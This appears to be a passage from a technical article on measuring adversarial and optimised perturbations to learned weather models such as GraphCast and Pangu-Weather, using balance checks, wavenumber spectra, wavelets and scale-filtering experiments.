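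A small forecast error does not guarantee good balance either. Wang and colleagues describe two forecasts of the tropical cyclone Meari whose errors differed by at most 10% in each of 15 fields, but whose scores for physical structure differed by 9.5 points on a 100-point scale.

Tropical cyclones are the hardest case, and the relevant test for them is gradient wind balance. *Climatological benchmarking of AI-generated tropical cyclones* (Weng and Gori, 2025) compared storms simulated by Pangu-Weather and Aurora, another learned model, with the same storms in ERA5. The comparison covered storms in the North Atlantic and western Pacific from 2020 to 2025, and Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* puts their number at about 200. Both models reproduced the storms' tracks well, but their winds were less likely than ERA5's to satisfy gradient wind balance.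 The deviations were largest near the storm centres, and both models placed the strongest winds too far from the centre.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, found the same failure in FourCastNet. In ERA5, gradient wind balance held at all distances from the centres of Category 5 storms, but in the forecasts it failed within about 200 km. They trained one version of the model on all storms and another without storms of Category 3 or above. Only the version trained on strong storms could forecast Category 5 intensities, but the balance failed in both.

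The result for Poly was the reverse. Within 125 km of that storm's centre, the winds in Bris mostly stayed within 5 m/s of gradient wind balance, while deviations in the analysis and the physics-based forecast were up to three times as large. This is partly because Pasquini and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to the heights before calculating slopes, which removed the noise. The rest of the explanation is that Poly was moving east, which strengthened the winds south of its centre and weakened those to the north, and Bris underestimated this asymmetry. An attack on a storm forecast should therefore be judged against analyses of storms of the same kind, with the same smoothing applied to both.

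## Reading the wavenumber spectrum of a perturbation

The spectrum of a perturbation δ shows how much of its variance lies at each horizontal scale, and therefore whether δ consists mainly of features the size of weather systems or of detail near the grid spacing. It also shows which wavelength ranges to separate when computing balance residuals. Both the spectrum and the residuals can be computed from δ and its grid alone.

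### From a gridded field to a spectrum

Spherical harmonics are wave patterns on a sphere, much as sines and cosines are wave patterns on a circle. Each harmonic Y_lm has a total wavenumber l, which sets its scale, and a zonal wavenumber m, which sets the number of waves around a circle of latitude. For each l, m runs from −l to l, so there are 2l + 1 harmonics of that scale. Any field on the sphere is a weighted sum of harmonics. For one variable of δ on one pressure level, the weights and the spectrum are

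a_lm = ⟨δ · Y*_lm⟩ and S_l = Σₘ |a_lm|²

where the angle brackets stand for an average over the area of the sphere and the star for the complex conjugate. If each harmonic has a mean square of one, the S_l add up to the mean square of δ.

The computation starts with a Fourier transform along each row of latitude, which gives an amplitude for every m. The coefficient a_lm is the sum of these amplitudes over all rows, each multiplied by the north-south profile of Y_lm and by the area of the row, which shrinks with the cosine of latitude. A wave needs at least two grid points per wavelength, so the largest usable l is about half the number of points around the equator. *VistaCast* (2026), which presents a learned model for forecasts several weeks ahead, therefore stops at l = 120 on a grid of 121 by 240 points. The limit is 180 on a 1° grid and 720 on GraphCast's 0.25° grid.

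Comparing the sum of the S_l with the area-weighted mean square of δ can reveal patterns that the grid can hold but the harmonics cannot represent. Up to l = 720 there are 721², or about 520,000, harmonics, roughly half the number of grid points. The 0.1 K checkerboard from the earlier example alternates in both directions, which is too fine for any of these harmonics. Its spectrum would be almost empty, and it would show up only as a shortfall of about 0.01 K² in the sum.

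Wind needs a different treatment. Augier and Lindborg (2012), in *A New Formulation of the Spectral Energy Budget of the Atmosphere*, point out that the eastward and northward components have no single value at a pole. They expand the vorticity ζ and the divergence d instead, which gives the kinetic energy at each total wavenumber as

E_l = r² / (2l(l + 1)) · Σₘ (|ζ_lm|² + |d_lm|²)

with r the Earth's radius. The factor in front undoes the amplification of short waves that comes from taking derivatives. With the two terms kept apart, we can compare divergence with vorticity at each scale separately. Near-equal energies are a sign of noise at l = 20, for example, but not in the mesoscale, which runs from a few kilometres to a few hundred, because there the two are of the same order in the atmosphere as well.

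Some published spectra show S_l, and others show the average per harmonic, C_l = S_l / (2l + 1). *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), which presents a neural network that produces analyses directly from observations, uses C_l. Because C_l falls faster than S_l by about one power of l, the same field may appear to fall as l⁻³ in one paper and as l⁻⁴ in another.

### White noise and the atmosphere

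White noise gives every harmonic the same expected variance, so C_l is flat and S_l grows as 2l + 1, the number of harmonics at degree l. Noise on a fine grid is therefore mostly small-scale, because a sphere has many more small-scale harmonics than large-scale ones. A grid with a limit of l = 180 has 181², or 32,761, harmonics. Half of the variance lies beyond about l = 127, at wavelengths under roughly 315 km, and only 5% is at 1,000 km or more. With a limit of 720, the halfway point moves to about l = 509, a wavelength of 79 km.

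The atmosphere's energy is concentrated at low wavenumbers, or large scales. Nastrom and Gage (1985) analysed measurements from commercial aircraft in *A Climatology of Atmospheric Wavenumber Spectra of Wind and Temperature* and found that kinetic energy fell roughly as the −3 power of wavenumber at synoptic scales (those of highs and lows) and as the −5/3 power in the mesoscale. Doubling the wavenumber therefore cuts the energy to an eighth at synoptic scales and to about a third in the mesoscale.

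Augier and Lindborg found that a version of ECMWF's physics-based model does not reproduce the shallower mesoscale slope. ERA5 comes from a coarser version of that model, so a perturbation with as much mesoscale energy as the real atmosphere may have more than anything in a learned model's training data.

### Analysis differences as the reference

As with balance residuals, the spectrum of δ should be compared with the spectra of differences between analyses, not with the spectrum of the full field. Suppose an attacker adds 1% of the height field's departure from its mean to the field. The spectrum of this δ has exactly the same shape as the field's spectrum, but δ deepens every large low and raises every large high at once, and observations determine those features well.

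The spectrum of the difference between two analyses is a tiny fraction of the field's spectrum at planetary scales, where the analyses agree closely. It is twice the field's spectrum at any scale where the analyses are unrelated, and the smallest scales may approach this limit. Forecast errors behave similarly. *Upscale versus "Up-Amplitude" Growth of Forecast-Error Spectra* (Rotunno et al., 2022) describes error spectra that stay flat up to the wavenumber where they meet the spectrum of the field. That meeting point moves to larger scales as the forecast proceeds.

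Gupta and colleagues computed one such reference, the spectrum of the difference between ERA5 and the analyses from which ECMWF starts its operational forecasts. The two typically differed by about 25 m²/s² in 500 hPa geopotential, or 2.5 m of height. Gupta and colleagues warn that this difference probably understates the error of ERA5, because the two analyses share observations and much of the assimilation system. ECMWF already uses spectra by total wavenumber to compare the spread of ensembles with their errors, as Rodwell, Clare and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scale-dependent evaluation and fair comparison of ensemble systems*.

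The reference is least reliable at the highest wavenumbers. Beyond l = 150, analyses from Gupta and colleagues' network differed less from ERA5 than ECMWF's operational analyses did, for every variable except geopotential. This was because the network's analyses were blurred, which left few small features to misplace. A reference built from blurred analyses would be too low at small scales and would make a natural δ look noisy. Lam and colleagues also found that ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses have noticeably different spectra at short wavelengths, perhaps partly because both were interpolated to a 0.25° grid.

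The spectrum of a single perturbation also differs by chance from its expected spectrum. For a random field without preferred places or directions, the relative standard deviation of S_l is √(2/(2l + 1)), about 43% at l = 5 and 10% at l = 100. Comparing the spectrum of δ with the range of spectra from many analysis differences is therefore safer than comparing it with their average.

### Two perturbations of equal size

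We construct a temperature perturbation on a 1° grid in two ways, once as white noise and once as a smooth random field. Both versions have a root-mean-square size of 0.3 K, close to the 0.34 K that Gupta and colleagues list as the spread of ERA5's ensemble at 850 hPa. For the smooth field, we use the formula that *FourCastNet 3* (2025) uses to generate random input for a learned model. The field's spectrum is proportional to (2l + 1) · exp(−k l(l + 1)), and with k = 0.0025, half of the variance lies at wavelengths of about 2,500 km or more.

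| | White noise | Smooth field |
|---|---|---|
| Variance at 1,000 km or more (l up to 40) | 5% | 98.5% |
| Variance from 400 to 1,000 km (l from 41 to 100) | 26% | 1.5% |
| Variance under 400 km (l above 100) | 69% | almost none |
| Root-mean-square temperature gradient | 0.6 K per 100 km | 0.09 K per 100 km |

Both perturbations satisfy the same limit on standard deviation. But if each extended from 1000 to 500 hPa at 45° latitude, the thermal wind relation would require the wind to change across that layer by about 12 m/s for the noise and 2 m/s for the smooth field.

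Mixing the two so that the smooth field supplies 90% of the variance and the noise 10% gives a map of broad warm and cold areas with some grain. In the spectrum, the smooth field dominates up to about l = 51, a wavelength of 780 km, and beyond that C_l levels off into a flat tail. Multiplying the height of the tail by the number of harmonics gives the variance of the noise, 0.009 K². A spectrum can thus separate parts of a perturbation that a single measure of size or a glance at a map would combine.

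The wavenumber spectrum S_l cannot show whether the large-scale part of a perturbation looks like weather, because it keeps the amplitude of each harmonic but discards the phase, which determines where crests and troughs fall. Randomising the phases would turn a cyclone into shapeless texture without changing S_l.

### How the measurement can mislead

On a regular latitude-longitude grid, points are closer together near the poles. Half of the rows lie poleward of 45° but cover only 29% of the Earth's surface, so a standard deviation without area weights exaggerates polar changes. Price and colleagues note that independent random values on such a grid also have extra power at high wavenumbers. They therefore draw GenCast's noise in spherical harmonics, which gave a small but consistent improvement. *Xaurora* (2026), which describes another generative forecasting model, reports that the same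 choice had a negligible effect. Area weights still matter for measuring δ, because an optimiser may not spread its changes evenly over the globe.

Sharp edges in a perturbation add variance at small scales. Arif and colleagues applied a spatial mask to one of their temperature perturbations. If such a mask ends abruptly, the jump at its edge gives the spectrum a tail that falls only as about l⁻², more slowly than the atmosphere's synoptic spectrum, so even a smooth warm patch can look noisy. The spectrum of δ should include the jump because the network receives it, but a second spectrum, computed after tapering the edge over a few hundred kilometres, shows whether the interior is also noisy.

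Other small-scale patterns may come from the model's architecture. GenCast transfers its input to an internal mesh of 41,162 nodes, spaced about 120 km apart, with one node for some 25 grid points. Lam and colleagues attribute small artifacts in GraphCast's spectra to such transfers between grid and mesh, and *WeatherNext 3* (2026) shows hexagonal patterns from the mesh in a newer Google model's rainfall forecasts. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) explains a related fault, aliasing, in which waves too short for a coarse internal mesh appear as false power at other wavenumbers. An attacker's gradients pass backwards through the same transfers, so they may leave the same patterns in δ. A narrow peak near l = 330 in an attack on GenCast would suggest that the mesh caused it. For a network that reads the grid in patches of 4 by 4 points, the equivalent peak would be near l = 360.

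A coarse grid cannot represent mesoscale perturbations. Vonich and Hakim worked with a 1° version of GraphCast and limit their conclusions to synoptic and planetary scales. When they passed their optimised states to Pangu-Weather's 0.25° grid, they set the missing harmonics to zero, so their changes contained no wavelengths shorter than about 220 km. An experiment at this resolution cannot show whether an attack on the full-resolution model would use mesoscale noise. Thinning a fine grid is worse, because it can make noise look like a large-scale signal. If we keep every fourth point of the 0.1 K checkerboard in each direction, the remaining values all have the same sign and look like a uniform warming of 0.1 K.

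### Wavelets for local detail

Every spherical harmonic extends over a large part of the globe, so the spectrum does not show where small-scale variance lies, and a small noisy area can fail to show up in it. Noise of 0.3 K inside a square 500 km wide has a global root-mean-square size of only 0.007 K. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, which follows eight learned models through two-year runs. After 250 days, GraphCast's 10 m wind had visible small-scale artifacts in several regions, but they covered too little of the Earth to be detected by a global measure of energy at wavelengths under 400 km.

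Wavelets are short wave patterns, each with its own position and scale. The simplest are Haar wavelets. For each block of 2 by 2 grid points, the Haar transform computes the mean and the east-west, north-south and diagonal differences. It then repeats the procedure on the coarser grid formed by the means. On a 0.25° grid near the equator, the first three rounds describe detail at wavelengths of about 56, 111 and 222 km. The checkerboard, which the harmonics miss, appears entirely in the diagonal differences of the first round.

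Setting the coarse means to zero and reversing the transform produces a map of only the fine detail. *Physics-Guided Dual Decoding and Spectral Supervision for Global 3D Hydrometeor Prediction* (2026) does this with forecasts of rain, and the same operation on δ would show where an attack placed its noise. Attackers can use wavelets too, as Deng and colleagues do in FABLE. For measurement, wavelets complement the global spectrum but do not replace it, because each round covers a factor of two in wavelength, the result changes if the blocks shift by one grid point, and the blocks become narrower towards the poles on a latitude-longitude grid.

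### Why forecasts are smooth

Many learned models train on the mean squared error of their forecasts, which rewards blurring. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) derive this in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*. Suppose the true pattern at some scale has variance one, and the forecast pattern has standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

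σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is smallest at σ = ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a forecast of full natural strength has an error of 1, the same as a forecast with no pattern at all. Halving its strength lowers the error to 0.75. A forecast storm in the wrong place counts as an error twice, once where the storm should be and once where it should not, so a model does better by weakening whatever it cannot locate.

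Small scales are the least predictable, so they lose the most strength. Subich and colleagues define effective resolution as the wavelength at which a forecast has lost a quarter of its natural variance. For GraphCast's five-day forecasts, this wavelength was about 1,250 km (l = 32), on a grid with 28 km spacing. Newer models still damp small scales. *AICON* (2026) reports this damping in an operational learned model, although that model's effective resolution is higher than that of other leading models.

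Their remedy is a modified training loss. Let P_l and Q_l be the variance of the forecast and the truth at wavenumber l, and c_l the correlation between them at that scale. The ordinary squared error is then

Σ_l [ (√P_l − √Q_l)² + 2√(P_l Q_l) · (1 − c_l) ]

The first term penalises errors in a pattern's strength and the second penalises errors in its position, but a model can shrink the second term by reducing P_l. Subich and colleagues replace √(P_l Q_l) in the second term with the larger of P_l and Q_l. Weakening a pattern below its natural strength then no longer reduces the penalty for misplacing it. The loss is smallest when strength and position are both correct, and if the model cannot locate a pattern, the loss is still smallest when the pattern has its natural strength.

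After further training with this loss, GraphCast produced sharp forecasts, and the weak bias in its tropical cyclones largely disappeared. Its long forecasts had slightly too much small-scale energy instead of too little. Subich and colleagues placed the new effective resolution where this excess began, at about l = 250, or 160 km, so the old and new figures use different criteria. In a version they trained only on single six-hour steps, the excess began at about 450 km.

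The smoothness or sharpness of a forecast is poor evidence of whether the perturbation δ was smooth or noisy. A model trained on squared error tends to produce a smooth forecast from either kind of δ because it weakens small scales. Froelich and Engelke (2026) report in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models* that attacks on cyclone forecasts even worsened the blurring, including in the version of GraphCast with the modified loss. The modified loss also makes the model supply detail of natural strength whether or not the input determined it.

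The denoising described earlier also smooths forecasts, and some models do it better than others. Lehmann and colleagues added white noise to each variable in the starting state, with the same standard deviation as the variable itself, which is far more than any inconspicuous attack could use. Aurora and SFNO gradually removed the noise and returned to realistic weather. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but settled into unrealistic fields, while GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, remained severely disturbed. The smaller noise that an optimiser leaves in δ may disappear more easily.

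Conversely, a forecast can be noisy even when its input is not. In Lehmann and colleagues' unperturbed GraphCast runs from ten starting dates, the small-scale energy of 500 hPa geopotential rose above ERA5's historical range after two weeks on average. A smooth false forecast may also come from a perturbation made almost entirely of grid-scale noise, so the spectrum of δ is needed to tell whether the perturbation is noisy.

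## Why optimisation leaves small-scale noise in a perturbation

A spectrum can show that a perturbation δ contains grid-scale noise, but not whether the noise helps to produce the false forecast. If the learned model responds strongly to the noise, filtering it out would stop the attack. But if the model damps the noise in the first step, filtering would change the map of δ without changing the false forecast.

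### Directions with large and small effects

For a small enough perturbation, the forecast changes in proportion to δ:

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + Jδ

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every forecast value with respect to every input value. For any such matrix we can find perpendicular input patterns v₁, v₂, … of unit size that J turns into perpendicular forecast patterns, so that Jvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ. The vᵢ are the singular vectors of J, and we can call σᵢ the gain of pattern i. Writing δ as a sum of these patterns, δ = Σ aᵢvᵢ, gives

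‖δ‖² = Σ aᵢ² and Jδ = Σ σᵢaᵢuᵢ

The size of δ depends only on the amplitudes aᵢ, while its effect on the forecast depends on each amplitude multiplied by its gain. If two patterns have equal amplitudes but gains of 10 and 0.01, they contribute equally to the variance of δ, but the first changes the forecast a thousand times as much as the second. The inert component of δ consists of the low-gain patterns.

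An attack on a single number leaves even more of δ undetermined. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the lowest wind speed predicted around London. To first order, that score changes by g · δ, where g is its gradient. A change to δ perpendicular to g has no first-order effect on the score, so nothing in the optimisation prevents it, even though it may alter the forecast over Australia.

### How noise enters and why it stays

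The first reason to expect inert noise in δ is that fine noise has low gain. In one test, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* added white noise with about a quarter of the amplitude of ECMWF's analysis error to GraphCast's geopotential. The difference between the perturbed and unperturbed forecasts shrank at first. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* reports that Pangu-Weather also damps random noise heavily in its first step.

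Because the perturbation enters only at the start, noise that the first step removes hardly affects the loss. Vonich and Hakim contrast this with a correction to the model's weights, which acts at every step and so affects every forecast state.

Low gain alone doesn't put noise into δ. If the loss is the squared distance to a target y*, its slope along pattern i is −2σᵢ(uᵢ · e), where σᵢ is the gain and e = y* − F(x + δ) is the remaining error. The slope is small when the gain is small but rarely zero, and the optimiser's step rule determines how far δ moves in response.

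In a simple example, an attack has only two input values, δ₁ and δ₂, both starting at zero. Raising δ₁ by one unit brings the forecast closer to the target by 1, while raising δ₂ by the same amount brings it closer by only 0.001. Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the slope, so with a step factor of 0.01, fifty steps take δ₁ to 0.5 and δ₂ to 0.0005, and δ₂ then accounts for a millionth of the perturbation's variance.

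Other optimisers use only the sign of each slope, so every value moves by the same amount at each step. Fifty steps of 0.01 take both values to 0.5 and move the forecast by 0.5005, of which δ₂ contributes 0.0005. Setting δ₂ to zero would remove half of the perturbation's variance but only 0.1% of its effect on the forecast.

Adam, the optimiser that Vonich and Hakim use, behaves in nearly the same way. For each input value it keeps a running average m of the slope and a running average v of the squared slope, and it moves the value by

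η · m / (√v + ϵ)

against the slope, where η is the step size and ϵ is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If the slope stays constant, m equals the slope and √v equals its magnitude. Their ratio is then plus or minus one, whether the slope is 1 or 0.001.

A slope that changes sign at random between iterations has less effect, because successive steps partly cancel. Fifty such steps move a value only about √50, or 7, step lengths from its start. In the example, δ₂ would end near 0.07 and hold 2% of the variance. But a weather model has many such values, and if there were twenty for each useful one, together they would hold 29% of the variance.

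On a real grid, a sign-type step equalises step sizes across places, levels and variables. In the London example, the gradient is likely to be strong and fairly smooth near London and upstream of it. Over the South Pacific it may be a thousand times weaker and mostly irregular. A sign-type step changes both regions by the same amount, so the irregular gradient becomes noise as large as the change near London. The step also turns the smooth part of the gradient into flat patches with sharp edges, which add variance at small scales.

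A size limit does not necessarily remove the noise. Suppose the limit in the two-value example is δ₁² + δ₂² ≤ 0.5. The best perturbation puts almost everything into δ₁ and moves the forecast by 0.707, while an even split moves it by 0.5005, which is 29% less. But sign-type steps keep the split even, because each step adds equally to both values and shrinking δ to fit the limit reduces both by the same factor. If each value instead has its own limit of 0.5, the even split is the exact solution, since lowering δ₂ would not allow a larger δ₁. Similarly, when each variable has its own limit, as in the GenCast attack by Imgrund and colleagues, a variable that hardly influences the target can be perturbed up to its limit without reducing how much the others can be perturbed.

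The amount of noise also depends on which variables the optimiser adjusts. *On the Effect of Neural Field Reparameterization for 4DVAR* (2025) represents the state as a continuous function computed by a small neural network and optimises the network's weights instead of grid values. Such networks fit smooth patterns more readily than fine ones, and in two-dimensional tests the method suppressed spurious high-frequency oscillations without a background error covariance.

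### Noise that lowers the loss

Some short-lived noise enters δ because it reduces the loss. In *Long-window 4DVar for reanalysis using a differentiable weather model*, Hakim, Whitaker and colleagues (2026) optimised starting states for NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines a physics-based core with learned components. Their loss measured the misfit to surface pressure observations every three hours over windows of two to seven days. It lacked the background term that keeps the analysis close to balance in ordinary 4D-Var, so they added a penalty on the squared rate of change of geopotential in the model's first time step.

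They tried the penalty at strengths of 2, 20 and 200 with a four-day window. The states optimised at strength 2 fitted the first pressure observations better than those at strength 20 (a mean difference of 0.96 hPa against 1.01 hPa), but their 500 hPa heights were further from ERA5. The optimisation had introduced structures that improved the fit at the observed places but made unobserved variables worse. These structures decayed within hours, and after about 18 hours the height errors at the two strengths were the same. Strength 200 removed the rapid initial decay but increased the error throughout the window because the observations had too little weight.

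Noise that vanishes within 18 hours may improve an attack's score if the attack scores every forecast step from the first onward, but not if it scores the forecast only at a target time several days ahead.

The penalty on the geopotential's rate of change also acts on some smooth perturbations, such as a smooth height change without a balancing wind. A smoothness penalty would hardly affect that height change, although much of it may have little influence on the forecast a few days later. The parts of a perturbation that have little influence on the forecast therefore need not be small-scale.

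### Inert noise and spurious sensitivity

Noise in δ can also be what makes the attack work. Let σ be a pattern's gain in the learned model and σ′ its gain in the real atmosphere. If σ is small, the pattern barely affects the forecast and is of little use to an attacker, even if σ′ is large and the model is wrong to damp it. If σ is large and σ′ is small, the model is spuriously sensitive to the pattern. If both are large, the model is responding to a disturbance that would also matter in reality.

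An inert pattern and one that exploits a spurious sensitivity can have the same spectrum and equally poor balance, because neither property depends on J. A model can also be spuriously sensitive to a smooth pattern. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) tested the derivatives of GraphCast and NeuralGCM, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) summarises a later comparison of both with MPAS-A, a physics-based model. GraphCast's derivatives kept a spurious sensitivity at the location of the perturbation, lacked the upstream structure that physics predicts, and overestimated the influence of moisture tenfold. NeuralGCM's derivatives were noisy from one vertical level to the next. GraphCast's exaggerated response to moisture would make a smooth humidity perturbation far more effective in the model than in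 the atmosphere.

Gains also differ between versions of one model. Pangu-Weather has four separate networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, ran forecasts with each network alone from slightly different starting states. With the 24-hour and 6-hour networks, very small differences jumped in the first step and then grew slowly, and their spectra roughly kept their shape. With the 1-hour network, the differences grew fastest at the smallest scales and spread to larger ones, as theory predicts for the atmosphere. At the smallest scales, their variance exceeded that of the differences between two unrelated states.

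Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the slow growth to training data that omit fast and small-scale processes. The 1-hour network, trained on more closely spaced data, is more sensitive to fine detail, but its forecasts are skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour network. Fine noise that has little effect on the 24-hour network may therefore have a large effect on the 1-hour one.

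### Filtering the perturbation and rerunning the forecast

An experiment can distinguish noise that changes the attacker's score from noise that doesn't. We split the perturbation δ by scale into a large-scale part δ_L and a remainder δ_S = δ − δ_L, then run the forecast from x, x + δ, x + δ_L and x + δ_S. We measure the effect of each perturbation as the change in the attacker's score relative to the forecast from x.

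| Effect of δ_L alone | Effect of δ_S alone | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the full effect | Almost none | The fine detail is inert |
| Almost none | Nearly the full effect | The model responds to fine detail |
| Part of it | Part of it | Both scales contribute |
| Little | Little | The two parts work only in combination |

The last row cannot occur if the linear approximation holds, because the separate effects must then add up to the full effect. In practice they may not. Vonich and Hakim optimised the starting state and GraphCast's weights together. In one setting, the two corrections reduced the forecast error by amounts that summed to 41% when applied separately, but by 79% when applied together.

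Because δ_S is defined as a remainder, it includes patterns too fine for spherical harmonics, such as the 0.1 K checkerboard. The cut between the parts should be gradual, because a sharp one adds ripples to both. Repeating the experiment with cuts at several wavelengths, such as 2,000, 1,000 and 400 km, would help to find where the effect disappears. For a model such as GenCast, all runs should use the same random numbers, or the comparison should average over many ensemble members.

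If δ_S has an effect, we can replace it with random fields of the same spectrum and run the forecast again. If these have a similar effect, the model is responding to small-scale noise in general. If only the optimised pattern has that effect, the response depends on the pattern's exact arrangement. Neither outcome shows that the sensitivity is spurious, because the atmosphere also responds to some small-scale disturbances. Testing whether it is spurious requires running δ_S in a physics-based model, preferably with a grid fine enough to represent it.

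Whether a component is inert also depends on the lead time. In the experiment above, GraphCast damped the white noise but did not remove it completely. From about day 3, the remaining difference doubled roughly every day, so it would be about 128 times as large on day 10 as on day 3. Removing δ_S might therefore leave a three-day forecast unchanged but visibly alter a ten-day one. The random replacements also show how much of that later change any noise of the same size would cause.

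### Starting states optimised to improve forecasts

The largest published set of optimised starting states comes from attempts to improve forecasts. P. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim first studied the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. They optimised GraphCast's starting state so that its forecast followed the weather that occurred, which reduced the ten-day forecast error by 85%. Pangu-Weather's forecast improved by a similar amount when started from the same state, which suggested that little of the improvement depended on errors peculiar to GraphCast.

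A much larger sample changed that conclusion. It consists of the 732 optimised states from *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, two for each day of 2020. The loss was the model's training loss, a weighted mean squared error, averaged over every six-hour step. The optimisation began with a two-day forecast and lengthened it by three days at a time, with up to 100 Adam iterations at each length. It included no penalty on the size or roughness of δ.

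Ten-day error fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. Forecasts from a subset of 61 states, optimised over 32 days at higher numerical precision, stayed useful by a common criterion for 27.5 days. Pangu-Weather's improvement peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%.

Some of this gap arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of GraphCast's two input times, has no input for vertical velocity, and needed the states interpolated to a finer grid. Noise that changes neither model's forecast cannot contribute to the gap, which must come from components of the perturbation that affect the two models differently. These include any noise that GraphCast damps but that harms Pangu-Weather's forecast.

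Averaged over all 732 cases, the perturbations have a clear large-scale structure. At 850 hPa, they cool the air over the subtropical oceans and warm it along the tropical rain belt. At 700 hPa, they dry the subtropics and moisten the rain belt. They also strengthen the rising motion in the rain belt and the sinking motion in the subtropics. Together these changes intensify the Hadley circulation, the overturning of air between the equator and the subtropics. Other studies have found this circulation too weak in ERA5, so part of the average perturbation may correct a real error.

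The average is a poor guide to any single perturbation, however. At 850 hPa, its magnitude is about 0.04 K, while individual perturbations vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.33 K. For the 500 hPa height, the magnitude is 0.63 m and the standard deviation is 5.0 m. The average pattern accounts for only about 2% of the variance in either variable. Averaging 732 cases reduces independent noise by a factor of 27, from 0.33 K to about 0.01 K, so its map would look smooth even if every perturbation consisted mostly of noise. When Vonich and Hakim added only the average to each starting state, the error fell by 1–2%, and nearly all of the improvement from the full perturbations came from the parts that differ from case to case.

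The published evidence about those parts is indirect, since neither this study nor its successor gives a wavenumber spectrum. The temperature perturbations are about as large as the spread of ERA5's ensemble, which is 0.34 K at the same level. The perturbations stop resembling later ones within 1 to 1.5 days, much sooner than ERA5's departures from its usual climate do. Perturbations to temperature and wind at starting times only 12 hours apart are much less correlated than those to height. Independent noise in temperature and wind would produce this, but so would real corrections that apply only to one moment. The standard deviation of the temperature perturbations also shows a faint web that follows GraphCast's internal mesh, a sign that the network's architecture helped shape δ.

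We can also roughly check balance from the published sizes. The wind perturbations at 200 hPa have standard deviations of 0.39 m/s eastward and 0.28 m/s northward, or 0.48 m/s in total. At 45° latitude, a wind of that strength balances a 5 m height perturbation only if the wavelength is around 6,000 km. At 1,000 km, the balancing wind would be 3 m/s. So either the height perturbations are mostly planetary-scale waves and broad shifts, or much of the height perturbation is out of balance with the wind. This comparison mixes two pressure levels and all latitudes, so it would be far better to compute a residual from the perturbations themselves.

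Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that their method can leave rapidly decaying noise in δ, but they give three reasons for thinking it less prone to adversarial effects. The first is that attacks maximise the loss, while their method minimises it. However, targeted attacks also minimise, using the same kind of formula to reduce the distance to a false forecast. The second is that the loss reached a clear lower bound in every case, and ten times as many iterations hardly improved it. This shows that the optimisation converged, but it could also converge on a perturbation that exploits a quirk of the model. The third is that the average pattern is physically consistent, but that pattern describes only a small part of each δ.

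### Penalising noise and consulting a second model

In the successor study, published in November 2026, Vonich and Hakim treat noise and model-specific components separately. To reduce noise, they penalise the Laplacian of δ, which at each grid point is the sum of the values at the four neighbouring points minus four times the value at that point. The penalty is the area-weighted sum of the squared Laplacian.

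This penalty falls steeply as wavelength increases. For an east-west wave with a wavelength of n grid points, it is proportional to the squared amplitude times 16 sin⁴(π/n). That factor is 16 for a wavelength of two grid points, 0.15 for ten and 0.0006 for forty, which is about 4,400 km on a 1° grid at the equator. A checkerboard, which alternates in both directions, has a factor of 64.

The penalty mainly affects the parts of the perturbation that have little effect on the forecast loss. Adding 0.01 δ₂² to the two-value example changes the slope along δ₂ from −0.001 to −0.001 + 0.02 δ₂, which is zero at δ₂ = 0.05. Sign-type steps then push δ₂ back whenever it exceeds 0.05. With δ₁ still at 0.5, δ₂'s share of the variance falls from 50% to 1%. A fine pattern with a high gain would mostly remain, because its large slope outweighs the penalty.

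The study then tested whether the smoother changes also helped Pangu-Weather. For 36 starting dates in 2017, it optimised the starting state together with a small correction to GraphCast's weights, and varied how strongly it penalised the size of each. GraphCast's error in 500 hPa height, averaged over ten days, fell by 74–80% whatever the balance between the two penalties. When the penalties most favoured changing the starting state, that change alone reduced GraphCast's error by 75% and Pangu-Weather's by 13%. Those runs included the Laplacian penalty, so suppressing fine noise was not enough to make the changes help both models equally. Much of the change that helps only GraphCast probably lies at scales that the penalty hardly affects, although without a spectrum we cannot tell how much noise remained.

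The acceptance rule described earlier had a larger effect. Under this rule, a change to the starting state must also improve Pangu-Weather's forecast, and an update that failed this test could change only GraphCast's weights. In the first 200 iterations, which used a five-day forecast for GraphCast, 17% of the proposed updates changed the state, 45% changed the weights, and the rest were of no use. In the next 200, which used a ten-day forecast, only 10% changed the state.

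| Reduction in ten-day height error from the changed state alone | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Without the acceptance rule | 79% | 14% |
| With the acceptance rule | 31% | 21% |

The gap narrowed from 64% to 10% mostly because GraphCast improved less (the figures in the first row of the table differ by 65 points because of rounding). GraphCast lost little overall, because the accepted state and the corrected weights together still reduced its error by 75%. The weight correction had absorbed most of what the rule kept out of the starting state. Errors that both models share can still pass the rule, and so can errors in ERA5, which supplied the truth for both.

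The number of iterations also matters. On half of the dates, optimisation without the rule, if stopped early enough, gave Pangu-Weather a better forecast than optimisation with it. Continuing to optimise for GraphCast alone could eventually make Pangu-Weather's forecast worse. Components that improve both models' forecasts apparently tend to enter δ early, and later iterations add more that improve only GraphCast's. The perturbation from a 1,000-iteration attack may therefore contain a larger share of model-specific structure than one from a 50-iteration attack.

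These experiments are relevant to attacks only by analogy, because they optimise the starting state to improve the forecast. Noise should accumulate in the same way in an attack, since that depends on the model, the optimiser and the form of the loss. The share of meaningful structure in the perturbation may differ, though. Optimising towards the truth can correct real errors in the starting state, whereas no real error there would account for a false storm that an attack adds to the forecast. Attacks also limit the size of the perturbation, and many target a single place instead of the whole globe.

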